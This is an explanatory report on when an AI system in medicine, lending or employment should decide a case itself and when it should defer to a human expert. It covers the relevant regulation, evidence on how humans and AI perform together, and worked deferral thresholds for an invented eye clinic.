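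California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must decide whether the care is necessary. The law still allows automatic approvals, so an insurer's system could approve straightforward requests and pass the rest to a clinician. It is less clear whether the system could ask for more records, because that could delay care.

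In the United States, a federal rule requires a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise to review a case before a Medicare Advantage plan denies care as medically unnecessary. These are private plans within the country's public insurance for older people. The agency that runs Medicare explained in 2024 that plans may use algorithms to assist them but must consider each patient's circumstances. For example, a plan may predict how long a patient will need nursing care after a hospital stay, but it cannot end the care based on that prediction alone.

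States also regulate how care providers use AI. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. Utah, by contrast, has waived some of its rules for a system that renews prescriptions.

### The FDA's line between advice and a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts certain decision support software for health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not legally binding. Software has to meet four criteria to escape regulation as a device:

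- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test result.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on it.

The eye clinic's model analyses photographs, so it would be a device even if its action space excluded direct decisions and it only advised a doctor.

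The third criterion affects how many options a system should show. A prioritised list of treatments can meet it, but a single specific answer does not. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), published three weeks after the revised version, found useful clarifications but no fundamental move towards deregulation.

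The FDA also considers urgency. It would not regulate some software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it would regulate a version that predicts them within the next 24 hours. It reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. An AI system that recommended doses for unstable sepsis patients would probably be a device for this reason. Advice to patients or their carers also falls outside the exemption, so moving a recommendation from a doctor's screen to a patient's phone can change its legal status. An entry on the action list should therefore record who receives the output and how soon they must act.

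A device can still make decisions directly if the FDA authorises it. In 2018, the agency authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for diabetic disease without a clinician interpreting them.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

None of these laws gives a complete test for human involvement, but the EU's data protection authorities described its main features in guidelines from 2018. Under these guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

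The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber in 2023. The company had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found the employees' involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers.

Decision theory leads to the same conclusion. If a reviewer signs every refusal, each applicant gets the outcome that the system chose, so the expected loss is the same as for a direct decision, plus the loss from the delay. Workload alone can lead a reviewer to sign everything. A reviewer with 400 refusals to sign in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, which is too short for a proper review. The designer should work out how long a proper review takes and limit the number of cases accordingly. Reviewers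 also need permission to disagree, because they will soon learn to agree if their manager questions every override but never an agreement.

### Can mandatory review fail to protect people?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that even sincere attempts at review often fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared the assumptions of 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The promise of oversight can also make a faulty system seem acceptable, and front-line employees may take the blame for errors that managers and vendors caused.

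Regulators also have difficulty telling whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess it. Even a healthy-looking override rate is weak evidence that a reviewer is catching errors. Suppose a lender's system refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer overturns 20 of the 1,000 refusals. If she chose those 20 at random, she would on average approve only 2 of the people wrongly refused, along with 18 whom the lender was right to refuse.

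Defenders of human review can reply that, besides catching errors, it lets people who contest a decision supply facts the system never had. For example, a bereaved customer can explain why they missed a bill. A reviewer can act on such facts without being better than the model at its own task. A named decision-maker also gives people someone to hold responsible, although this is unfair if the reviewer had neither the time nor the information to decide differently.

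Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review before adoption. He does not propose removing the human and letting the system decide. His criticism is most convincing against rules that a reviewer can satisfy just by signing, and less convincing against a right to contest a decision with new evidence or a requirement to corroborate it from an independent source. An organisation should not assume that its reviewers make the system safer, even where the law requires them, until it has tested them on cases with known errors.

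### Effects on the action space

| Rule | Decision covered | Effect on the action space |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including some scores | Removes direct decisions unless an exception applies; adds human intervention and a way to contest |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Any output of a high-risk system | Adds override, reversal where possible and a safe stop; requires two people to confirm most remote biometric matches |
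| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Generally permits direct decisions with safeguards; restricts those that use sensitive data |
| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | Discipline and dismissal | Removes direct decisions; requires corroboration if the employer relies primarily on the system |
| California SB 1120 | Health plans' decisions on medical necessity | Removes denial, delay and modification by AI; leaves approval and deferral |
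| Medicare Advantage rules | Denials of care as medically unnecessary | Removes direct denials; requires expert review |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Advice on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease | Bans no action, but device rules can apply to image analysis, urgent advice and advice to patients |

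## Choosing between deciding and advising

A designer who has removed the actions that the law reserves for a person still has many that could go either way. The system can take such an action itself, or it can advise an expert who decides. Both arrangements have the same three kinds of loss:

total loss = loss from wrong decisions + loss from waiting + cost of the expert's time

When the system decides directly, it takes almost no expert time and causes almost no delay. Advising an expert is worthwhile only if the advised expert's mistakes do less harm than the system's would, by enough to justify the expert's time and the wait. Six considerations affect which option is better.

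| Consideration | Favours a direct decision | Favours advice | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The system beats the expert | The expert beats the system | Try both, alone and together, on the same cases |
| Information | The expert sees only what the system sees | The expert knows something more | Apply a statistical test to past decisions |
| Reversibility | Someone will soon notice and undo a mistake | Harm is permanent or hard to notice | Trace past errors: how long they lasted and how many people repaired |
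| Time | Waiting does harm | The case can wait | Time the whole process, including the queue |
| Volume | Experts cannot review every case properly | Cases are few | Multiply cases by the minutes a proper review takes |
| Responsibility | The provider accepts liability and can fix faults | Only an expert can justify the decision | Agree in writing who investigates and who pays |

### Comparing the system, the expert and the two together

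Many studies compare advised experts only with unadvised ones. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 15 studies covering 498 physicians and found that physicians diagnosed more accurately with help from a large language model. This supports offering physicians the help, but the comparison cannot show whether the model would have done better alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper compares their results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

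People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which one that was. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one study illustrate the difference, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI in both.

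| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

An organisation would have lost 4 points of accuracy by using the AI only for advice on the reviews, and 17 points by letting it decide about the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

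The averages don't reliably predict how any particular system will perform, because results varied enormously between experiments. Participants ranged from doctors to people doing small paid tasks online, and many current models did not exist when the studies ended. The baseline is also hard to beat, because it is the result of whichever party turned out to perform better, whereas an organisation has to choose in advance. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of sharing the work.

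A more hopeful explanation for the poor average is that people in most of the studies had little chance to discover when the AI was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Combinations of people and AI tended to outperform the better of the two alone when people got this feedback (g = 0.12) and to do worse when they didn't (g = −0.17), although neither effect was clearly different from zero.

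Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its output. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better party (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30, but it was based on only 24 results, and the true effect could plausibly be below zero. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern. Even so, a pilot in which experts never learn how their cases turned out could underestimate the value of advice.

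### Testing whether experts know something more

An expert can be less accurate than a model and still have useful information that the model lacks. For example, a doctor might notice that a patient takes blood thinners but weigh the other facts badly. Comparing her accuracy with the model's would hide the useful part of her judgment.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that can detect whether an expert uses information the model lacks. Suppose a doctor sees two patients whose model inputs are identical. She admits one and discharges the other, and only the admitted patient turns out to need treatment. If she had only the model's inputs, she was guessing between the two, and across many such pairs she should be wrong as often as right. If she is right much more often, she must be using other information.

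The hypothesis under test is that the outcome Y and the expert's decision Ŷ are independent once the inputs X are known, which statisticians write as Y ⊥ Ŷ | X. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect past cases, each with the model's inputs, the expert's decision and the outcome.
2. Pair cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
3. Calculate the expert's loss on these cases, for example by counting errors.
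4. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two decisions. Calculate the loss again, and repeat the whole shuffle many times.
5. Find the share of shuffles in which the loss is lower than the expert's real loss, breaking ties at random. If the share is very small, chance is a poor explanation for the expert's performance.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel to hospital. The model was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk based on nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return within the same period.

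| Pairs of patients | Swaps that would add errors | Swaps that would remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |

You can check the first row by hand. Only six of the 100 pairs matter, because swapping the others leaves the number of errors unchanged. Deciding each of these six swaps by coin toss gives 64 equally likely results. One has fewer errors than the doctors made, and six have the same number. Counting half of the ties gives 4/64, or 6.25%, which is close to the p-value from 1,000 random shuffles. With 500 pairs, 23 matter, and the doctors were right in 21 of them, so they evidently knew something beyond the nine facts.

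Pairs that are only roughly alike can cause false alarms, because the doctor may have responded to a small difference in the inputs. Alur and colleagues prove an upper limit on the risk:

chance of a false alarm ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ] + 1/(K + 1)

Here α is the chosen cut-off for the p-value, L is the number of pairs and K is the number of shuffles. ε measures how far the worst-matched pair departs from a fair coin toss, and is zero when the inputs are identical, as in all four rows above. With 100 pairs, even an ε of 0.001 would add almost 10 percentage points to the limit. The test therefore works better with a short list of inputs than with hundreds, because two patients rarely match on that many.

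A positive result shows that the expert has useful information, but not how much it would improve decisions or who should make them. The designer might find out what that information is and add it to the model. A negative result can mean only that there were too few pairs, as in the first row. The test also assumes that the expert's decision doesn't change the outcome it is supposed to predict, which is often false in medicine.

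The emergency data also show why comparing accuracy requires weighing the losses from each type of error. About 42% of the patients needed to be in hospital. The next table converts the published error rates into numbers per 1,000 patients and applies two invented ratios of the loss from a missed case to the loss from a needless admission.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Missed cases | Needless admissions | Loss if a miss is 10 times as bad | Loss if a miss is 50 times as bad |
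|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 55% | 4 | 441 | 481 | 641 |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 66% | 13 | 331 | 461 | 981 |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 79% | 113 | 93 | 1,223 | 5,743 |

The most accurate rule has by far the highest loss under both ratios. Allowing for rounding in the published rates, the doctors and the middle rule have about the same loss at 10 to 1, and the doctors have a lower loss at 50 to 1. A supplier could truthfully describe a rule here as "more accurate than doctors" even though it misses more than a quarter of the patients who need hospital care.

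### Advising radiologists

If experts know something the model doesn't and the model is accurate, giving them its output ought to help. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients. The researchers separately varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and blood results. One group read every case under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged each answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

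The AI used only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but didn't improve their accuracy on average, because the predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. Reading also took about 4% longer with the predictions. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

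Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own view, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both had looked at the same image. The model that best fitted their behaviour was roughly:

new log-odds = 0.26 × (log of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × (own log-odds)

The odds are p/(1 − p), and the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the condition is present than when it is absent. An ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1, but count only the evidence the AI adds to what they have already seen.

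Suppose that one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 30% because of a shadow on the X-ray. The AI also gives 30% because of the same shadow, so it adds no information and the estimate should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence and gave it full weight would reach 62%. With the fitted weights, the result is about 40%. Someone who trusts the AI too little can therefore still move too far towards it when both rely on the same evidence.

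The researchers then calculated the cheapest arrangement for each level of the AI's prediction, at $10 per human reading. Most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI decided almost every case alone if a missed finding cost less than $100. If a miss cost enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases. Radiologists who saw the prediction would have received many more cases if they had combined the information correctly.

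This is strong evidence that showing experts an accurate prediction may achieve nothing. It is weaker evidence against advice in general, since the experiment covered one display and one algorithm, first published in 2019, and about 48% of the radiologists did improve with it. Giving each case to either the machine or the expert can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) describes a case with four possible answers, in which the machine has one yes-or-no fact and the expert has another. Each fact rules out two of the answers, so either one alone is right half the time, and so is any scheme that chooses between them. A model that receives both facts is always right.

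The expert can also report an observation or an estimate for the system to combine with its own data. In the radiology experiment, a simple statistical formula that did this scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The radiologists gave their estimates without knowing about the formula, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that people might report differently if they knew a machine would make the final decision.

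### Reversibility, time, volume and responsibility

A mistake causes less loss if it can be corrected in time. In the invented eye clinic, losses of 100 for a missed disease and 10 for a needless referral mean that a patient should be referred when the probability of disease is above 9.1%. Suppose the clinic photographs every discharged patient again after three months, and this catches 80% of missed cases before any lasting harm. The average loss from a miss falls to 20, and the threshold rises to 10/30, or 33%. Direct discharge is then reasonable for many more patients, but only if they come back, so the clinic should calculate the average loss using the share of invited patients who actually return.

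Waiting can cancel out an expert's advantage. Suppose the system's mistakes cause a loss of 10 per case and an advised expert's cause a loss of 8. Advising the expert is better if there is no delay, but a three-day queue with a loss of 1 per day raises the expert's total to 11. Turchi and colleagues observe that some decisions allow time for an extended exchange between person and machine, while others need an immediate response. A designer should time the process at its busiest, because an average can obscure the nights when nobody is available.

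Volume determines whether expert review is feasible. The radiologists in the experiment took 2.8 minutes per patient, so 10,000 X-rays a week would take 467 hours, or about 13 people working 35 hours each. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that AI is best at the repetitive, high-volume or data-driven parts of a job, while people are best at the parts that need emotional intelligence or understanding of context. High volume also multiplies mistakes. At this scale, a system that wrongly clears one patient in 1,000 would harm ten people a week, and if they all have the same unusual feature, nobody may notice the pattern for months.

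Responsibility is harder to quantify. Turchi and colleagues point out that when people and AI reach a decision over several exchanges, it is difficult to trace who contributed what. A decision the AI makes alone is easier to trace, but someone has to answer for it. Since 2019, the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. A buyer can ask for this in the contract, and can learn something about the supplier if it refuses.

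### Screening for diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, the American system that screens photographs of the eye without a clinician, has only three possible outputs. If it detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, it tells staff to screen the patient again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result. It doesn't choose a treatment or look for other eye diseases, and it is authorised only for adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

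In the pivotal trial, published by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, staff at ten primary care sites photographed the eyes of 900 patients. A specialist reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected 173 of them, or 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 90%. Both figures exceeded the minimums set in advance, which were 85% and 82.5%.

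The trial had no comparison group examined by eye specialists in the usual way, so it shows that the system met a fixed standard but not whether specialists would have done better. The system settles a case without an expert only when it tells the patient to return in 12 months. In the trial, 25 of the 581 patients who received that result had the disease. Annual screening gives the system another chance to find it, which makes a miss less harmful, though some patients won't return.

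The system is now sold as LumineticsCore, and the FDA has authorised competitors that also work without a clinician. Use grew slowly at first. Tens of millions of Americans have diabetes, yet an analysis of US insurance claims up to mid-2023 found that only two medical uses of AI, one of them retinopathy screening, had more than 10,000 claims.

### Clearing skin lesions in the NHS

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of skin lesions from patients whose doctors suspect cancer. When it identifies a lesion that is not cancer, it can remove the patient from the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the images. The patient may still go to a non-urgent clinic.

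The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM or a rival product. The final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows services to use DERM while they collect the missing evidence. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives this period as three years. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026, when it updated the plan for collecting evidence.

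NICE says only that DERM may detect cancer about as accurately as a dermatologist who examines the patient or the images, and that automated use could identify more lesions that need no further review. The main reason to let DERM decide is therefore to save dermatologists' time. If a dermatologist checked every lesion that DERM cleared, accuracy might improve slightly, but the service would save much less of that time.

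NICE requires a health professional to review the case when the patient has black or brown skin, so the same software advises on some patients and decides on others. Designers can do the same when evidence for one group is limited, provided the extra review doesn't make that group wait much longer.

The monitoring arrangements are less reassuring. According to NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025), Skin Analytics has to monitor DERM's performance, but hospitals have to only if they have agreed to. The company has an interest in good results, so a hospital would be wise to follow up some cleared patients itself. If it followed up 3,000 and found no cancers, it could be 95% confident that DERM had missed a cancer in fewer than about one in 1,000 cleared patients.

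NHS England has since become more favourable to direct decisions. *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, published by the company Skin Analytics, reports that guidance from December 2025 recommends that hospitals already using DERM move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". The phrase does not specify a level of accuracy, so each hospital has to decide what would justify its confidence.

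### Is advice always the safer choice?

An expert who receives advice from an AI can stop an absurd output, and tests on past cases may miss rare failures. These reasons for having the AI advise rather than decide are strongest when a system is new or its mistakes are permanent. But the protection depends on the expert noticing the AI's mistakes without adding others. In the experiments where AI was better alone, people's changes did more harm than good overall. Advice also harmed the radiologists' readings when the AI was unsure, which is when a designer might most expect an expert to help. Automation bias also makes experts less likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

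Requiring an expert can also mean that nobody decides, because some patients never see the expert. A randomised trial of autonomous retinopathy screening, published in 2024, involved 164 Americans aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. The trial did not measure whether the examinations saved patients' sight. Designers have to compare the loss from letting the system decide with the loss from what would otherwise happen, including missed appointments.

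### Do experts only add error?

Respectable evidence supports the opposite claim. Alur and colleagues cite a large body of research in which people predict less accurately than even simple statistical models. Most of the radiologists would also have done better by copying the AI. If experts add only noise, removing them saves money and improves decisions.

Yet the emergency doctors had useful information that no model with the same nine inputs could reproduce, even though they were right much less often than the best simple rule. Unaided radiologists also beat the AI on cases where it was uncertain. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists supported by AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. A designer who removes an expert loses both what she knows and her skill in using it, which her average accuracy combines into a single number.

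The claim is more plausible for a narrow task in which the expert sees exactly what the system sees. Even then, a sensible designer would want evidence that the system has a lower loss than the expert on local cases, and that the test for extra information detects none despite plenty of matched pairs. If both conditions hold, having an expert approve every case is hard to justify on accuracy grounds, and she would probably do more good reviewing appeals.

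## Dividing cases between the system and experts

An organisation can let the system decide cases in which a mistake is unlikely or would have minor consequences, and defer the rest to an expert. The designer then needs a rule for choosing which cases to defer, and the standard rule is more than fifty years old.

### Chow's reject rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow studied programs that sort cases into categories but may decline to answer. Such a program can make fewer mistakes by declining more cases, so someone has to decide how many refusals are acceptable to avoid one mistake. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace this research to Chow and summarise the rule. If a mistake has a penalty of 1 and declining a case has a penalty of c, the program should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. Researchers call declining a case "rejection",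 so a "rejected" loan application is one that a person will look at, not one that the lender has refused.

To derive the rule, give a wrong answer a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0. If the likeliest category has probability q, choosing it has an expected loss of 1 − q. Declining is better when c is smaller than that:

c < 1 − q

q < 1 − c

When c is 0.1, the program answers only if it is at least 90% confident. If there are only two categories and c is above 0.5, it should never decline, because the more likely category always has a probability of at least 50%.

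In the eye clinic, some mistakes are worse than others and the burden of handing over a case depends on who receives it, but the rule doesn't account for either difference.

### Adding an expert to the eye clinic

In the invented clinic, a missed disease has a loss of 100 and a needless hospital referral a loss of 10. Suppose the system can also defer to an expert, who looks at the photographs and discharges or refers the patient. Each review adds a loss of 2 for the expert's time and the patient's wait.

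If the expert never makes a mistake, deferral always has a loss of 2. It is better than discharging the patient when:

2 < 100p

p > 2%

It is better than referring the patient when:

2 < 10(1 − p)

p < 80%

A perfect expert should therefore see every patient whose probability of disease is between 2% and 80%. The range is lopsided because discharging a sick patient is worse than referring a healthy one, which only wastes a hospital appointment. So the system can refer a patient at 85% on its own, but it should not discharge a patient at 5%.

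Now suppose the expert has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that she finds 90% of the patients who have the disease, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that she clears 95% of those who don't. The expected loss of deferral includes her mistakes:

expected loss = 2 + 0.10 × 100p + 0.05 × 10(1 − p) = 2.5 + 9.5p

Setting this against each of the other actions gives two thresholds:

2.5 + 9.5p < 100p, so p > 2.5/90.5, or about 2.8%

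2.5 + 9.5p < 10(1 − p), so p < 7.5/19.5, or about 38.5%

The lower threshold hardly moves, but the upper one falls by half. For a patient at 60%, immediate referral has an expected loss of 4, while asking the expert has an expected loss of 8.2, of which 6 comes from the chance that she misses the disease. The clinic therefore should not ask her, even though she is right about such patients 92% of the time.

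In the clinic of 1,000 patients, the 800 with a 1% chance of disease still go home without a review, while the 200 with a 21% chance now go to the expert instead of straight to hospital. She finds about 38 of the 42 who have the disease and needlessly refers about 8 of the other 158. The loss for this group falls from 1,580 to 899, which includes 400 for the reviews, and the clinic's total loss falls from 2,380 to 1,699.

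This calculation assumes the expert is equally good with every photograph. She may well do worse with the ambiguous ones, which are the ones she would receive. If her sensitivity on them were 70% and her specificity 85%, the band would shrink to between 4.9% and 16.9%, so the clinic should send the patients at 21% straight to hospital. A designer should measure experts' accuracy on the kind of case the system would defer, because their average accuracy over all cases could be misleading.

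### Scarce expert time

A review also costs more if it keeps another patient waiting. Suppose this raises the review cost to 4, so the expected loss of deferral becomes 4.5 + 9.5p. The thresholds are then:

4.5 + 9.5p < 100p, so p > 4.5/90.5, or about 5.0%

4.5 + 9.5p < 10(1 − p), so p < 5.5/19.5, or about 28.2%

At a review cost of about 7.7, the band disappears and the system should not ask this expert about anyone.

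Managers are more likely to know how many reviews an expert can do in a day than what each review costs. Pugnana and colleagues prove a rule for that situation, which is to consult the expert on the cases where her input most reduces the expected loss, with a cut-off just high enough to stay within her daily limit. The table applies the rule to five patients in the clinic.

| Probability of disease | Loss without a review | Loss from the expert's mistakes | Benefit of a review, before its cost |
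|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.0 (discharge) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 8% | 8.0 (discharge) | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 8.5 (refer) | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 21% | 7.9 (refer) | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 35% | 6.5 (refer) | 3.8 | 2.7 |

At a review cost of 2, the expert should see all five patients. If she has time for only three, she should see those at 8%, 15% and 21%. A review cost of 4 selects the same three, so a manager can find the right cost by raising it until the expert has time for every case in the queue.

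This clinic would waste the expert's time by deferring the cases closest to 50%, where the model is least certain, although doing so is a common shortcut. For a patient at 50%, referring at once has an expected loss of 5, while the expected loss from the expert's mistakes alone would be 5.25.

A fixed cut-off also sends the expert more patients on some days than on others. The clinic can let the queue grow, or it can raise the cut-off on busy days, but then patients with the same risk are handled differently depending on the day. For some patients, taking another photograph might cost less than an expert's review, but that is a separate action with its own cost.

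### Miscalibrated probabilities

The thresholds lead to good decisions only if the probabilities compared with them are accurate. Suppose the 800 patients whom the model puts at 1% really have a 4% risk. The system discharges them at an expected loss of 4 each, but expert review would have reduced this to about 2.9, including 2 for the review itself. Over the whole group, the mistake adds nearly 900 to the loss, which is more than the expert saved on the other 200 patients.

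Many models are overconfident, giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a model squares the odds, so that a true risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, becomes odds of 1 to 81, or 1.2%. If the clinic keeps its thresholds of 2.8% and 38.5%, the expert will see patients whose true risk is between 14.4% and 44.2%. The system will discharge a patient with a true risk of 14%, at an expected loss of 14 instead of 3.8.

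This error leaves the patients in the same order of risk, so a performance measure based only on that order cannot detect it. The clinic has to compare the stated probabilities with what happened. If the system gives each of 300 patients a 1% probability of disease, about 3 should have it, and 12 would be a clear sign that the stated probability is too low. The clinic can then correct the probabilities, or choose the cut-offs that give the lowest loss on its own past cases.

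Either remedy needs outcomes for patients nobody reviewed. If the expert sees only the deferred cases, the clinic will learn a lot about patients inside the band but almost nothing about those the system sent home. The clinic should therefore also have the expert review a random sample of patients outside the band, even though most of those reviews will find nothing.

### Learning when to defer

Experts are better at some cases than others, and a single figure for sensitivity hides this. In learning to defer, developers train a system on past cases that include the expert's decisions, so that it can estimate which cases she handles well. The system has two parts, a predictor h that gives an answer and a deferral rule r that decides who handles the case. Mozannar and Sontag score both parts with one joint loss:

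L(h, r) = E[ℓ(x, y, h(x)) × 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓexp(x, y, m) × 1{r(x) = 1}]

Here x is the information about the case, y the right answer and m the expert's answer. E is the average over cases, and each 1{...} equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The predictor's loss counts when r is 0, and the expert's when r is 1. The expert's loss can include a fee for her time.

If the loss simply counts wrong answers, the best predictor chooses the likeliest answer, and the best deferral rule is:

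defer when P(expert is right | x) ≥ highest P(y | x)

The system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right. This rule would be a mistake in the eye clinic. For a patient with a 5% chance of disease, "no disease" is right 95% of the time and the expert is right 94.75% of the time. The system would therefore keep the case and discharge the patient, at an expected loss of 5. Deferring would have an expected loss of about 3, including 2 for the expert's review. A designer who uses learning to defer in medicine or lending should therefore put the real losses into the joint formula instead of counting errors.

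Training the predictor and the deferral rule together can produce a better team than training an accurate predictor first and adding deferral later. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a predictor that can only separate categories with a straight line. No straight line can separate the categories in the larger group, but the expert classifies every case in it correctly. A predictor trained alone is fitted to both groups and does well on neither. Joint training lets the system send the larger group to the expert, so the predictor can learn to classify the smaller group well.

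The joint loss is hard to minimise directly, because a count of mistakes jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives the training procedure no slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth substitute, or surrogate, that treats deferral as one more label. For a disease that is present or absent, the model produces three scores, and a standard formula turns them into shares s that add up to 1. The surrogate for each case is:

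loss = −log s(y) − 1{m = y} × log s(defer)

The first term of the loss falls as the share for the right answer grows. The second term falls as the share for deferral grows, but only on cases the expert got right. Suppose patients of a certain kind have a 70% chance of disease, and the expert is right about 90% of them. The average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Dividing each number by their total of 1.9 gives shares of 0.37 for "disease", 0.16 for "no disease" and 0.47 for "defer". Deferral has the largest share, as the best rule requires.

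Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising the surrogate leads to the best rule, but their proof assumes the model can take any form, and real models are more limited. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe later work which found that minimising this surrogate may fail to find a model that makes no mistakes, even when one exists among the permitted models. They supply surrogates that are guaranteed to find such a model, including when there are several experts. In practice, the obstacle is usually getting the data, because developers need past cases with both the expert's decision and a trustworthy right answer.

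### Several experts

When there are several experts, each becomes an extra label with its own cost, so a system with three possible answers and four experts has seven labels. Mao and colleagues also cover a two-stage version, in which the predictor already exists and counts as one of the experts. Developers then train only the part that assigns cases, which suits an organisation that has bought a model and cannot change it.

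Suppose the eye clinic also employs an optometrist, whose reviews cost 1 and have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Asking the optometrist has an expected loss of 2 + 19p. If the original expert's reviews cost 2, the optometrist should see patients with p between 2.5% and 5.3%, and the expert should see those between 5.3% and 38.5%. Adding the optometrist then lowers the expected loss by at most about a quarter of a unit per patient. If the expert's time is scarce and her reviews cost 4, the optometrist should see everyone between 2.5% and 26.3%, and the expert only the few between 26.3% and 28.2%.

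The multiple-expert formula deals with each case separately and doesn't limit anyone's hours, so the cost assigned to each expert has to reflect their workload. Without a higher cost for the busiest expert, the system could send her every difficult case.

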